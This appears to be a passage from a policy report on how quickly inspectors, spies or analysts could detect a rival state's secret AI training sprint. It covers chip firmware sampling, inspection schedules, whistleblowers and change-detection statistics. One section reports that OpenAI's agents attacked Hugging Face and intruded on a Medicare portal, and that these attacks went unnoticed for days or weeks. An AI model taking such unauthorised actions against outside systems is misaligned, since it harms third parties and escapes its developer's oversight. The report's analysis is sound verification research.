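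If a fraction f of the chips took part in a run and inspectors examine n at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

For f = 1%, sampling about 300 chips gives a 95% chance of including at least one from the run, whether the owner has 100,000 chips or ten million. This assumes every chip in the run has recorded a hash. In Shavit's example, a chip makes a copy once every ten days on average, so the chance that it has made at least one in T days is 1 − e^(−T/10). Multiplying f by that chance gives the figures below for a run on 1% of the chips.

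| Days between samples | Participating chips with a trace | Chips to inspect each time for 95% | Longest wait for that confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95% | 314 | 60 days |
| 14 | 75% | 397 | 28 days |
| 7 | 50% | 594 | 14 days |
| 1 | 10% | 3,147 | 2 days |

The longest wait is about twice the interval between samples because a run may start shortly after one sample and leave too few traces before the next. Re-running the work and confirming the result would add time. More frequent copies would reduce the number of chips to inspect, but each copy briefly stops the chip, which may hold up the rest of the training run.

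A large dash would be easier to find than the table suggests. The 300,000-chip run would use a sixth of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates are in China. Inspectors could then reach 95% confidence with a weekly sample of 35 chips or a daily sample of 188. But every chip in the country would have to carry the firmware and appear on the inspectors' list. Shavit concedes that many older chips lack the necessary security features. He would also exempt some chips until inspectors can reliably tell large training runs from other computing.

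The rule that inspectors enforce can delay detection more than the sampling does. Shavit assumes a limit on the total computation in a run, so a copy made before the run reaches that limit doesn't prove a violation. If the limit were half the size of the 48-day run, no copy could prove a violation until day 24. A limit of one-eighth would move that to day six, but many more legitimate runs would exceed it.

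The number of inspectors needed to detect very large runs looks manageable. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could find any run of 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips worldwide, with 90% probability and within 30 days of its end. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. But detecting a run 30 days after it ends is too late to interrupt a dash. Shavit suggests a lower limit and continuous sampling for governments that want to catch a run before it finishes.

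### Six layers, mostly unbuilt

Baker and colleagues combine many of these methods in a proposal dated July 2025. It has six layers, each meant to be capable of verifying an agreement largely on its own:

- security features built into AI chips
- taps on the network between chips
- analog sensors, such as power meters, combined with re-running declared work
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
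- national intelligence work

A complete layer has to do four jobs. It must confirm that declared work ran as described and that the models involved comply with the rules. It must also show that known data centres have done no undeclared work and that nobody has hidden a large stock of chips. Any of the four can be the weak point. For example, even a perfect check on declared work would miss training in a building that inspectors don't know about.

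The proposal covers work on the scale of thousands of chips running for several months, but a run on many more chips could do as much computing very quickly. For example, 3,000 chips running for 90 days provide 270,000 chip-days, which 300,000 chips would provide in less than a day.

Baker and colleagues think the three layers based on people could offer some assurance with little preparation, though they say it is unclear how effective these layers would be. They expect that determined states could get around the three technical layers until substantial research and construction has been done. Based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, they found plausible ways to address every problem they identified, but many of the technologies have not yet been built or tested against opponents. Scher and Thiergart similarly judged in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years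 of work. They hoped that inspectors with generous access could replace some of the missing technology.

The 2026 experiments improve the outlook for the sensor layer, and two of the proposal's authors took part in them, but they cover only its simplest parts. Measurements on one chip or in a simulated data centre are still far from tamper-proof sensors across hundreds of thousands of chips.

### When the data exist but nobody notices

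AI developers have far better access to their own chips and logs than any inspectorate would, yet they can be slow to notice what their systems are doing. On 11–13 July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, nine days after it began, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face had disclosed it four days earlier. OpenAI learned only in August of an intrusion on 18 June into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. That delay of at least 44 days was slightly longer than a six-week dash.

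Neither case involved a secret training run, and a team watching for one particular change would probably be quicker. But a foreign inspectorate would know much less about normal activity on the chips than OpenAI does. Even if a classifier returns a result in three seconds, interpreting and confirming that result takes just as long as before.

OpenAI's training pauses in the same year could be used to test outside monitoring, because their approximate dates are public. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. In late September it said it would pause other training of its most capable models, along with evaluation and inference that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India. An analyst who knew which sites hosted this work could check whether their heat or electricity use changed around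 those dates.

The size of any change in load would depend on what happened to the chips. If computers drawing 200 megawatts at full power went idle and used 30% of that, their load would fall to 60 megawatts. If OpenAI gave the chips to customers or other projects, the total load might hardly change. A clear drop on the right dates would therefore be good evidence that outsiders can detect a large change in use, but a steady load would show little.

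## Periodic and short-notice inspections

An inspector inside a data centre can read logs, attach instruments and question staff, but the owner may have weeks between visits to do forbidden work. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem, and they decide how often to visit based on how quickly a country could turn stolen material into a weapon.

### The nuclear timetable

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not secretly take nuclear material out of peaceful use, which is called diversion. Its 2001 glossary defines detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. This should roughly match the conversion time, the time needed to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA assumes the worst case, in which the country already has a hidden workshop, has tested its methods and has built every other part of the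 weapon.

| Diverted material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals applied to countries where the agency had not ruled out undeclared nuclear work. For the most dangerous material, they were looser than the rule implies. A country that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have finished making weapon parts from it about three weeks before the next inspection.

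The IAEA's 2022 edition keeps the conversion times but no longer lists the monthly and yearly goals among its safeguards concepts. The agency now plans its inspections country by country, after analysing how each country could obtain bomb material.

### How often to visit during a six-week dash

For AI, the matching worst case is a developer with its chips installed, its software tested and its staff ready. Only the dash itself remains, so the conversion time is six weeks. Visiting every six weeks would still be too slow, because inspectors might arrive on the last day. The interval between visits has to leave time for analysis and for a response:

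longest interval = length of dash − analysis − response.

If analysis and confirmation take a week and a response takes two more, inspectors must visit at least every 42 − 7 − 14 = 21 days.

Monthly visits would not reliably meet this deadline. If the dash began at a random moment, a visit would fall within the first 21 days 70% of the time. But a developer who knows the dates would start just after a visit. The next visit would come on day 30 and the alert on day 37, leaving five days to respond instead of 14.

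A visit also has to reveal the dash, and it may not, because a hall full of chips looks the same whatever they are computing. Suppose each visit has a 50% chance of revealing it. Visits every three weeks would then catch half of all dashes in time, even if the developer started just after a visit. Weekly visits would give inspectors three chances by day 21 and catch 88%, if the result of each visit were independent of the others.

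### What unpredictability gains

Inspectors who can't visit more often can make their visits harder to predict. Avenhaus and Canty (2005), in *Playing for time*, study this as a game between an inspector and a violator who gains more the longer the violation goes unnoticed. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the solution for one extra visit between two thorough checks.

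Suppose a 30-day month has a thorough check at each end and one visit in between. If the violator knows the date of the visit, the inspector should come on day 15. The violation then lasts 15 days, whether it starts on day 0 and is caught on day 15 or starts just after the visit and is caught on day 30.

Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, works out what happens if the violator has to choose a starting time without seeing when the inspector comes. The inspector picks a random day, with later days somewhat more likely, but never comes after about day 19, because the month-end check would soon catch a late start anyway. If t is the fraction of the month that has passed, the chance that the visit has already happened is

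P(t) = −ln(1 − t), for t up to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

The violator then gets 1/e of the month on average, or 11 days instead of 15. The inspector needs many possible dates to achieve this, because with only two the violator still gets 15 days, and with four the average is 13.

The benefit is smaller if inspectors might miss the violation during the visit. The figures below come from applying Avenhaus's formulas to a 30-day month, ignoring false alarms.

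| Chance that the visit detects a violation | Known date | Unpredictable date |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 days | 11 days |
| 90% | 16 days | 12 days |
| 50% | 20 days | 18 days |
| 20% | 25 days | 25 days |

At 20%, surprise gains less than half a day. Inspectors with weak instruments should therefore improve the instruments before they worry about the timetable.

Random timing can even help a violator who can watch for inspectors. A data-centre owner notices when they arrive, so if they make only one random visit each month, the owner can wait for it and then start. That leaves 19 days on average before the month-end check, which is worse for the inspector than the fixed date on day 15. Avenhaus therefore finds that a fixed date is best against a violator who can react to the visit.

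Inspectors can avoid this weakness by holding a lottery every morning with a one-in-30 chance of an inspection, however recently they last visited. Visits would still be 30 days apart on average, but a developer who started a dash just after one would face a 51% chance of another within 21 days, compared with none under a fixed monthly schedule.

This example differs from Avenhaus and Canty's game because a dash has a deadline, and detection after that deadline is of little use. *A sequential attribute sampling inspection game for item facilities* (2001) similarly models inspections with a critical time to detection.

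If visits are reliable, making them slightly more often works better than scheduling them by lottery. A fixed visit every three weeks, about 17 a year, would always meet the 21-day deadline, while a lottery with the same number of visits would meet it only 64% of the time. But an owner who knows the date can switch to innocent work for the day and resume the dash afterwards. A sensible timetable would therefore combine visits every three weeks with a few surprise ones.

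### How quickly inspectors can get in

Challenge inspections are prompted by a suspicion instead of a timetable. They can be fast once someone suspects something, but the latency also includes the time it takes to become suspicious. Arms-control treaties set very different deadlines for letting inspectors in.

| Inspection | Notice and access | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA routine visits | 24 hours' or a week's notice, depending on the material; some unannounced | Operating |
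| IAEA visits under the additional protocol, a broader agreement | 24 hours, or 2 hours for another building at a site already under inspection | Operating in countries that have accepted it |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspections | 12 hours before inspectors reach the country, then up to 108 hours to let them inside the site | In force, but no known use |
| New START, on American and Russian nuclear forces | 32 hours before inspectors reached the country; they named the base after arriving | Expired on 5 February 2026; no visits since March 2020 |

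Under the chemical weapons treaty, five days can pass between notice and entry. That delay is acceptable at a chemical factory, where the pipes would still be contaminated, but a data centre can change programs within hours. The treaty also lets the host cover sensitive equipment and log off computers before inspectors enter. An AI inspection under that rule would reveal little more than the number of machines.

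Countries don't always meet the deadlines. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two places in Iran where it suspected undeclared nuclear work, but its inspectors didn't get in until August and September. In 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's 2001 glossary lists denial of access as a possible sign of diversion, so a refusal can itself be a warning, though an ambiguous one, because a country may also keep inspectors out to protect military or commercial secrets.

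### Finding out afterwards

The visits in Iran also show that inspectors can uncover old activity. The suspected work dated from the early 2000s, yet samples taken in 2020 contained uranium particles.

Computing leaves no comparable dust, so an inspector who arrives after a dash depends on job logs, power records, saved copies of the model, or the traces that Shavit's firmware would store on each chip. If these survive and the inspector can trust them, they may show which chips took part, when they started and who gave the order. That would help establish responsibility, but with visits every 90 days, inspectors might not find the evidence until 48 days after a six-week dash had ended.

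The owner may also have deleted or forged the records. Inspectors could guard against this by having each machine send a signed summary of its log every hour to a computer outside the owner's control. A missing summary could alert inspectors during the dash, without a visit.

### A draft agreement for data centres

Physical inspections could begin before most other checks are ready. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. But these measures would verify only the stock of installed chips, and a rival making a dash may change only how it uses them.

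The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), under which the United States and China would lead a halt to progress towards superintelligence. It calls for continuous on-site monitoring instead of periodic visits. The monitoring would apply to every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

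Member countries would have 120 days to find these chips, declare them and gather them in monitored buildings. The buildings might have to be within 12 hours' travel of an international airport so that inspectors could reach them. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inside the buildings, a new technical body could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, and re-runs of declared work. If the body couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

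The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Any run above 10²² would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. These inspectors could examine all the training code and data under supervision, and the technical body could ask for copies of the model.

Only a continuous presence could enforce limits this low, because the illustrative 300,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ operations in 2.3 hours. An inspector who came every three weeks could still interrupt a six-week dash, but only long after it had broken the limit.

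Resident inspectors have been used before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which ended in 2019, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's missile plants around the clock. They could weigh departing vehicles and sometimes x-ray them, but they could not enter the plants. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Scher and colleagues also point to the IAEA's network of more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors.

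For suspected secret sites, the draft adds challenge inspections, up to 20 a year in each country. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision by the executive council. Until then, officials from a member country could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. That would make it hard to remove chips but wouldn't stop anyone from deleting files.

The council's decision on an inspection could take longer than getting access to the site. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and both would have to agree to an inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it within 12 hours. The draft would also let the inspected country reject individual inspectors.

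Suppose satellites or informants raise a suspicion on day 10 of a dash. The accused country takes the five days that the draft allows it to explain itself, and the council spends three days deciding. Inspectors get in a day later and need a week for analysis. The alert comes on day 26, two days before the deadline for a two-week response. If access took five days, as the chemical weapons treaty permits, the alert would come on day 30 and miss the deadline.

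### Secrecy and cost

Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information and impose costs on industry. To protect against this, they propose that inspectors be barred from removing data or storage devices and that the site log what they look at. Military data centres could rely more on automatic instruments than on foreign visitors. The trusted data centre that Scher and Thiergart propose for re-running declared work would also help keep the code secret.

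These measures protect files better than ideas, because an expert who reads the training code can remember a new method. The risk is smaller under MIRI's draft than under a looser agreement, since approved training runs could use only techniques on a shared list. However, the draft also requires the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. A rival would get the evidence sooner, but this would also give it commercial and military information.

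The staffing cost looks manageable for large sites. Keeping two inspectors on duty at a site at all hours takes about ten people working 35 hours a week. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's September 2026 catalogue would therefore need about 860 inspectors, roughly three times as many as the IAEA had in 2021. At an assumed $300,000 each per year, they would cost about $258 million a year, less than a tenth of the price of 100,000 H100s.

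Extending the system to every group of more than 16 chips would cost much more, which is partly why the draft calls for moving small clusters into larger buildings. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues hope that better security on the chips will eventually reduce the need for visits. They cite an estimate that developing it would take two to five years, and think fitting it to existing chips could take one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

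### Audits and embedded evaluators

As of December 2026, no publicly known international AI agreement in force gives one country the right to inspect another's data centres. In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. These let the two governments ask each other questions but give neither the right to enter the other's buildings. American export officials visit some foreign buyers, but mainly to check where chips are.

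Companies have made voluntary commitments that resemble inspections. On 29 September 2026, six American technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord isn't legally binding. Such an auditor checks whether a company follows its own procedures and may look only at records from months earlier.

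An evaluator embedded in an AI company, with access to staff and schedules, might learn within hours that the company had moved its chips from serving customers to research. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic, an American AI developer, committed in September 2026 to hosting evaluators from outside organisations, and that OpenAI promised to do the same.

MIRI's draft would also place auditors inside high-risk organisations, but the American and Chinese governments would supply them and receive their reports. A company's own evaluators have no duty to report to a foreign government. China would learn what an American company's evaluators had seen only if they published it, the American government passed it on, or someone inside the company leaked it.

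## Human sources, intercepted communications and public traces

As long as no country may inspect another's data centres, a government that suspects a rival of rushing ahead on AI has to learn much of what it needs from what people tell its spies, write to one another or publish. Instruments may miss a better algorithm or an order to move chips to research, but the people responsible usually leave behind messages, documents and code.

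The time needed to learn of such a change depends mainly on whether the observer already has access. An agency that reads a laboratory's internal messages could collect an order to reassign 200,000 chips minutes after it is sent and get it to an analyst within hours. An agency without access first has to find a flaw in the laboratory's software or an employee who will talk, which can take years. An average delay would be misleading, because an agency equally likely to get an alert after one day or after two years has a mean delay of about a year, which is far from either outcome.

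### Three secret weapons programmes

The United States detected the first Soviet nuclear test quickly because the wind carried radioactive dust out of the country. On 3 September 1949, five days after the explosion, an American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska caught some of the dust on its filters. According to the National Security Archive, Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, assigned the job of building a detection system in September 1947, but an interim network was not running routinely until spring 1949. A test in 1948 might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Soviet leaders did not know that the Americans could identify a blast this way, according to History News Network, but a developer planning a dash today would know about the satellites.

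American intelligence did much worse on the programme behind the test. It had estimated mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and a CIA office repeated that date on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the explosion. The CIA's spies had reported that factories in Soviet-occupied Germany were making purified calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal, but the office hadn't considered their reports. Soviet spies had saved their country a year or two in building the bomb, and spies at the British Embassy told Moscow how the Americans had detected the test.

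The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden far longer. The Soviet Union set up the programme's main research organisation, Biopreparat, in the mid-1970s under a civilian cover story (Hoffman, 2010, *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*). In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. That October an émigré newspaper in West Germany ran a vague story about an explosion at a military factory and as many as a thousand deaths, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Western governments had suspicions but no proof.

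Proof came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes. In late October 1989 he walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. British intelligence checked his identity within hours and flew him to England. The American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990, more than six months after he defected. Although Pasechnik was senior, his knowledge was limited because Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know about the highest-level decisions.

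Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom, took about three years to become public. Satellite images later examined by the IAEA showed that construction had resumed there in 2006. Iran told the agency about the plant on 21 September 2009, and the American, British and French leaders revealed it publicly four days later. American officials said they had watched the site for several years while they gathered evidence of its purpose, so they learned of it sooner than the public did. Even this slow alert came before the plant had begun enriching uranium.

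| Programme | Date of the change | First sign abroad | Official disclosure or protest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear test | 29 August 1949 | 3 September 1949 | 23 September 1949 | 25 days |
| Soviet biological weapons | Mid-1970s | October 1979 | 14 May 1990 | About 15 years |
| Fordow | 2006 | Date not public | 25 September 2009 | About 3 years |

Detection took days only when a physical signal crossed the border and instruments were already in place to pick it up. Anthrax spores also escaped, but they landed inside a closed country, and the West waited ten years for someone who could explain the release.

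### What was public before DeepSeek's R1

AI researchers publish far more than Soviet weapons scientists did, yet governments can still miss what they write. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by DeepSeek's models, according to *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, after more than a year of public signs.

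| Date | What became public | Time before R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Chinese press profiles of the company and its ambitions | More than a year |
| January 2024 | The first of its main research papers | About a year |
| July 2024 | An interview with its founder in the Chinese outlet 36Kr | About six months |
| 20 November 2024 | A preview of R1 that anyone could try | 61 days |
| 25 December 2024 | The weights of V3, the model on which R1 was built | 26 days |
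| 26 December 2024 | V3's official release | 25 days |

DeepSeek's preview model was the clearest warning. DeepSeek (2024) claimed that the model matched o1-preview, which was then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, on two sets of mathematics problems. Outsiders could test DeepSeek's model for themselves.

Specialists quickly recognised that DeepSeek's V3 mattered. Willison, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*, called the release very significant before DeepSeek had announced it. Another programmer, Paul Gauthier, had already tested it on a set of coding tasks, where it came second only to OpenAI's o1. Washington was much slower. In From the New World's *How DC Missed DeepSeek*, the writer reports never hearing the company mentioned in Washington in 2024 and says that technical knowledge usually takes about two years to reach policymakers.

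If senior officials first noticed DeepSeek when R1 came out, they were two months behind the preview, a delay longer than a six-week dash. They may have known more than they admitted. Some Pentagon staff had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot by autumn 2024, and what the intelligence agencies knew is classified. The Cipher Brief also acknowledges that the signs are easier to spot in hindsight, because China has so many technology companies. Even so, private analysts had identified DeepSeek by name.

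Fist told Congress that America's first reaction relied on DeepSeek's account of its own model, with no independent analysis. He proposed a team that would judge foreign models before release, using research papers, code and indirect signs of capability. Such a team could have shortened the delay after 20 November, but DeepSeek had made the advance internally before then, and how long before isn't public.

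DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. These would draw about 2 megawatts, far too little for a search of satellite images to find the site reliably.

### Papers, staff, vacancies and customers

DeepSeek wanted attention, while a developer in a dash would try to avoid it. Some traces are harder to suppress than others.

| Trace | Likely delay | Main weakness against a dash |
|---|---|---|
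| Research papers | Whatever the developer chooses | The developer can stop publishing |
| Staff movements | Days if someone announces a move, otherwise months | Existing staff can do the work |
| Job notices | Often appear months before new staff start | A dash leaves no time to recruit |
| Changes in service to customers | Hours to days | Idle chips can hide the change |
| Whistleblowers | Days to decades | Nobody may talk |

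Most of these delays are estimates from how each trace arises, because there is little measured evidence.

If a company stops publishing, that may be a clue that its work has changed, but the gap takes time to notice. American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer carried such work, and he wrote to Stalin urging work on a bomb.

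Papers also show who works for a company. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) lists V3's contributors by name and marks those who had left. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of 211 of the 223 people named in DeepSeek's five main papers. They found a core of 31 who had worked on all five, and 49 people who had at some point held a position at an American institution. They collected their data in February 2025, after R1 had come as a surprise, but an intelligence agency could have done much of this before R1, since four of the papers were already out.

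Such career records can also mislead. The database listed some contributors at American hospitals and companies in 2025, so some entries may belong to other people with the same name. It takes affiliations from publications, so it may list researchers who change jobs under their old employer until their next paper. If 20 well-known researchers suddenly left their universities for a secret project, their colleagues would notice long before the database showed the change.

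Job notices are better evidence of a gradual build-up than of a sudden acceleration. A company that advertises for people to run a 300,000-chip training system reveals its plans to rivals months in advance. Once it has hired those people, it can start a training run without posting another notice.

Customers may be the fastest public source of evidence that a developer has redirected chips. Suppose a developer uses 300,000 chips to serve customers, and 80% of that capacity is in use at the daily peak. It could take away 60,000 chips and still meet peak demand with the remaining 240,000. If it took 100,000, customers would probably face slow answers or refusals at the next day's peak. A foreign agency with a few ordinary customer accounts could measure these delays and refusals automatically.

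A rival that noticed new limits on a developer's service would still have to work out the cause. In March 2025 OpenAI limited image generation because a popular new feature had overloaded its chips. To a customer, this would look much the same as OpenAI moving chips to research. A developer could also prepare an excuse by announcing maintenance or launching a popular product on the day it moved the chips.

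### How likely is it that somebody talks?

Whistleblowers can reveal things that no outside measurement can, such as a project's purpose. Scher and colleagues would use whistleblowers and interviews to help enforce a ban on dangerous AI research. How quickly whistleblowers expose a secret depends on how many people know it and how willing each of them is to talk.

Let n people know about a dash, and let each talk at a rate of r per year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one talks within t years is

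1 − e^(−nrt).

If r is 1%, the chance of a leak during a six-week dash is 44% when 500 people know and 6% when only 50 do. A developer therefore has a strong reason to keep the group small, but it would be difficult to move hundreds of thousands of chips without telling the engineers who run them.

The 1% rate is invented, and Biopreparat's record suggests a far lower rate for a closed state. The organisation had tens of thousands of employees. If it averaged 20,000 over 15 years, its first senior defector came after 300,000 person-years. At that rate, the chance of a defector emerging from a group of 500 people in six weeks would be about one in 5,000. The rate at an American company is probably much higher, since employees can travel freely, change jobs or call a journalist. But many would complain to a manager or regulator first, and a foreign government might hear nothing until long afterwards.

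### Whether AI laboratories are easy to penetrate

Hendrycks and colleagues, whose theory of deterrence relies on espionage, think spying on AI companies is easy. They argue that an agency could spy on most of these companies with only a "zero-day" (a flaw unknown to the software's maker) in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agency could then read about a new method or a change of plan almost as soon as employees discussed it.

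Spies may also be able to gather information through physical access to a rival's hardware. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warn about data centres that rent space to several companies. These hold roughly a fifth of the world's computing capacity. American and Chinese tenants can end up side by side, and a technician could plant a listening device or swap a component. Shah and Feldman give no example of anyone doing this to an AI developer, and the largest training runs may be less exposed because big developers often have whole buildings to themselves.

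AI Frontiers agrees that security at Western laboratories is lax, though it sees some signs of improvement. It expects Chinese laboratories to be much harder to infiltrate, because they have close ties to a government that faces few limits on watching its own citizens. It also warns that a state could spread false information to make its AI seem less advanced than it is. An agency that had broken into the right account might then read messages written to mislead it.

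These views are compatible if one country's laboratories are easier to spy on than the other's. China might learn of an American dash within hours, while the United States might take months to learn of a Chinese one. A government that feared sabotage could also tighten today's lax security before a dash by moving a small team to an isolated network. A spy who had been reading the company's ordinary messages would then be unable to see the team's.

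The public can check very little of this, because an agency with good access has every reason to hide it. *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (Truman, 1949) said only that an explosion had occurred "within recent weeks", and Truman's government kept its methods secret for many years. AI companies don't always announce intrusions either. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their technology. OpenAI told its staff that April but not the public, who learned of it from the New York Times in July 2024. The company believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The breach supports the view that outsiders can obtain a laboratory's messages, but it doesn't show whether any state was already reading them.

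## How long it takes to be sure: false alarms and combined evidence

A slower chatbot, a warmer roof or an intercepted message could each be a sign of a dash, but most odd readings have an innocent cause. An observer who raises an alert at every one will often be wrong, but waiting for certainty may take until the dash is over.

Suppose an analyst estimates a data centre's load once a day from thermal images. The load is normally 150 megawatts, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation, or typical size, of 30 megawatts. A dash then raises the load to 180 megawatts. If the analyst raises an alarm whenever a reading reaches 210 megawatts, detecting the rise would take about six days on average, but chance would cause a false alarm every 44 days on average. Raising the limit to 243 megawatts would cut false alarms to one per 1,000 days, but the average delay would then be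 55 days, longer than a six-week dash.

### Page's test

The analyst can do much better by using earlier readings as well as the latest one. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces the problem to factory quality control. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart plotted measurements on a chart and raised an alarm when one fell outside fixed limits. This method is simple but slow to reveal small changes. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements, a method now known as the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM.

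For each reading x, the test compares two probabilities: f₁(x), how likely the reading would be after the change, and f₀(x), how likely it would be if nothing had changed. The natural logarithm of their ratio is the evidence from that reading. It is positive if the reading fits a change better and negative if it fits normal conditions better. The analyst keeps a running total, W, which can't fall below zero:

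new W = max(0, old W + ln[f₁(x) ÷ f₀(x)]).

The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold b. Without the floor at zero, a quiet year would leave a large negative total that evidence of a real change would have to cancel out before W could rise above zero.

In the example, the evidence from each reading is x − 0.5, where x is the number of standard deviations by which the reading exceeds 150 megawatts. If W starts at zero, x values of 1.5, 0.2 and 1.3 take it to 1.0, 0.7 and 1.5. Before the dash, x averages zero, so W tends to fall by 0.5 a day until it reaches the floor. During the dash, x averages one, so W tends to rise by 0.5 a day.

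Let G be the average number of readings between false alarms. Setting b to ln(G) guarantees at least that many. For one false alarm per 1,000 days, b is ln(1,000), or 6.9, and W needs about 14 days to climb that far at 0.5 a day. In general,

delay in readings ≈ ln(G) ÷ I,

where I is the average evidence from one reading after the change. If the readings follow a normal distribution and the change shifts them by d standard deviations, I = d²/2. A shift of one standard deviation therefore gives I = 0.5.

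In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that no other test can do substantially better than Page's when false alarms are rare. He judged each test by its worst average delay, over every possible start date and every possible series of earlier readings. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, says this was the first proof that Page's test is optimal in the worst case. Lorden's measure suits a contest between states because, according to a later result cited by Veeravalli and Banerjee, it equals the longest delay an adversary could cause by watching the observer's readings and choosing when to start.

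### What a lower false-alarm rate costs

Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, making them rarer adds fairly little delay. Going from one per 1,000 days to one per 10,000 adds less than five days in the example. Weak evidence adds far more, because I depends on the square of the shift. If the load rose by only half a standard deviation, I would be 0.125 and the delay about 55 days. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is invisible in a plot of the readings. Their algorithm needed about 500 readings to detect it.

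Less frequent readings also lengthen the delay. One false alarm per 1,000 days is one per 143 weekly readings, so an analyst with one image a week would need

ln(143) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 9.9 readings,

or about 10 weeks. The lower threshold makes up for only a small part of the lost evidence. A meter that recorded the average load over each week would do much better than a weekly snapshot.

The formula is an approximation whose percentage error becomes small only when G is very large. It overstates the delay at the values used here. A more precise calculation, with the threshold set to give exactly one false alarm per 1,000 days, yields a delay of about 10 days for daily readings and nearly seven weeks for weekly ones. The formula is better at predicting how the delay grows as G increases. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) simulated a shift of half a standard deviation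 and found that the delay rose with ln(G) at the predicted rate.

The calculation also assumes that the daily errors are independent, which hot weather can upset here just as it does in regional electricity figures.

### Adding sources

When sources have independent errors, the analyst can add their evidence. If a second daily measurement is as informative as the first, I doubles to 1.0 and the delay falls from 14 days to seven. The second source might be a count of slow replies from the developer's chatbot, which doesn't depend on cloud or roof temperature.

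Sources with shared errors help less. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. For k equally good sources whose readings follow normal distributions,

I = k × d² ÷ [2 × (1 + (k − 1) × r)].

The table applies this to a shift of one standard deviation, with one false alarm per 1,000 days.

| Daily sources | Independent errors (r = 0) | Partly shared (r = 0.5) | Identical (r = 1) |
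|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 days | 13.8 days | 13.8 days |
| 2 | 6.9 days | 10.4 days | 13.8 days |
| 5 | 2.8 days | 8.3 days | 13.8 days |
| 10 | 1.4 days | 7.6 days | 13.8 days |

At r = 0.5, even an unlimited number of sources could not provide more evidence than two independent ones. Analysts can easily overlook this when many reports agree. Ten news articles and an industry database that repeated Khazna's premature statement about the steel at Ajman would have looked like 11 sources, but all would have contained the same mistake. An analyst should therefore trace each report to its origin before counting it as a separate source.

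Signs of a dash may also appear at different times. A developer might receive chips one week, draw more power the next and restrict customers the week after. Halme and Koivunen describe a version of Page's test that keeps a separate total for each source and raises an alarm when the sum of the totals passes a threshold. This test works well even if the change doesn't reach every source at once.

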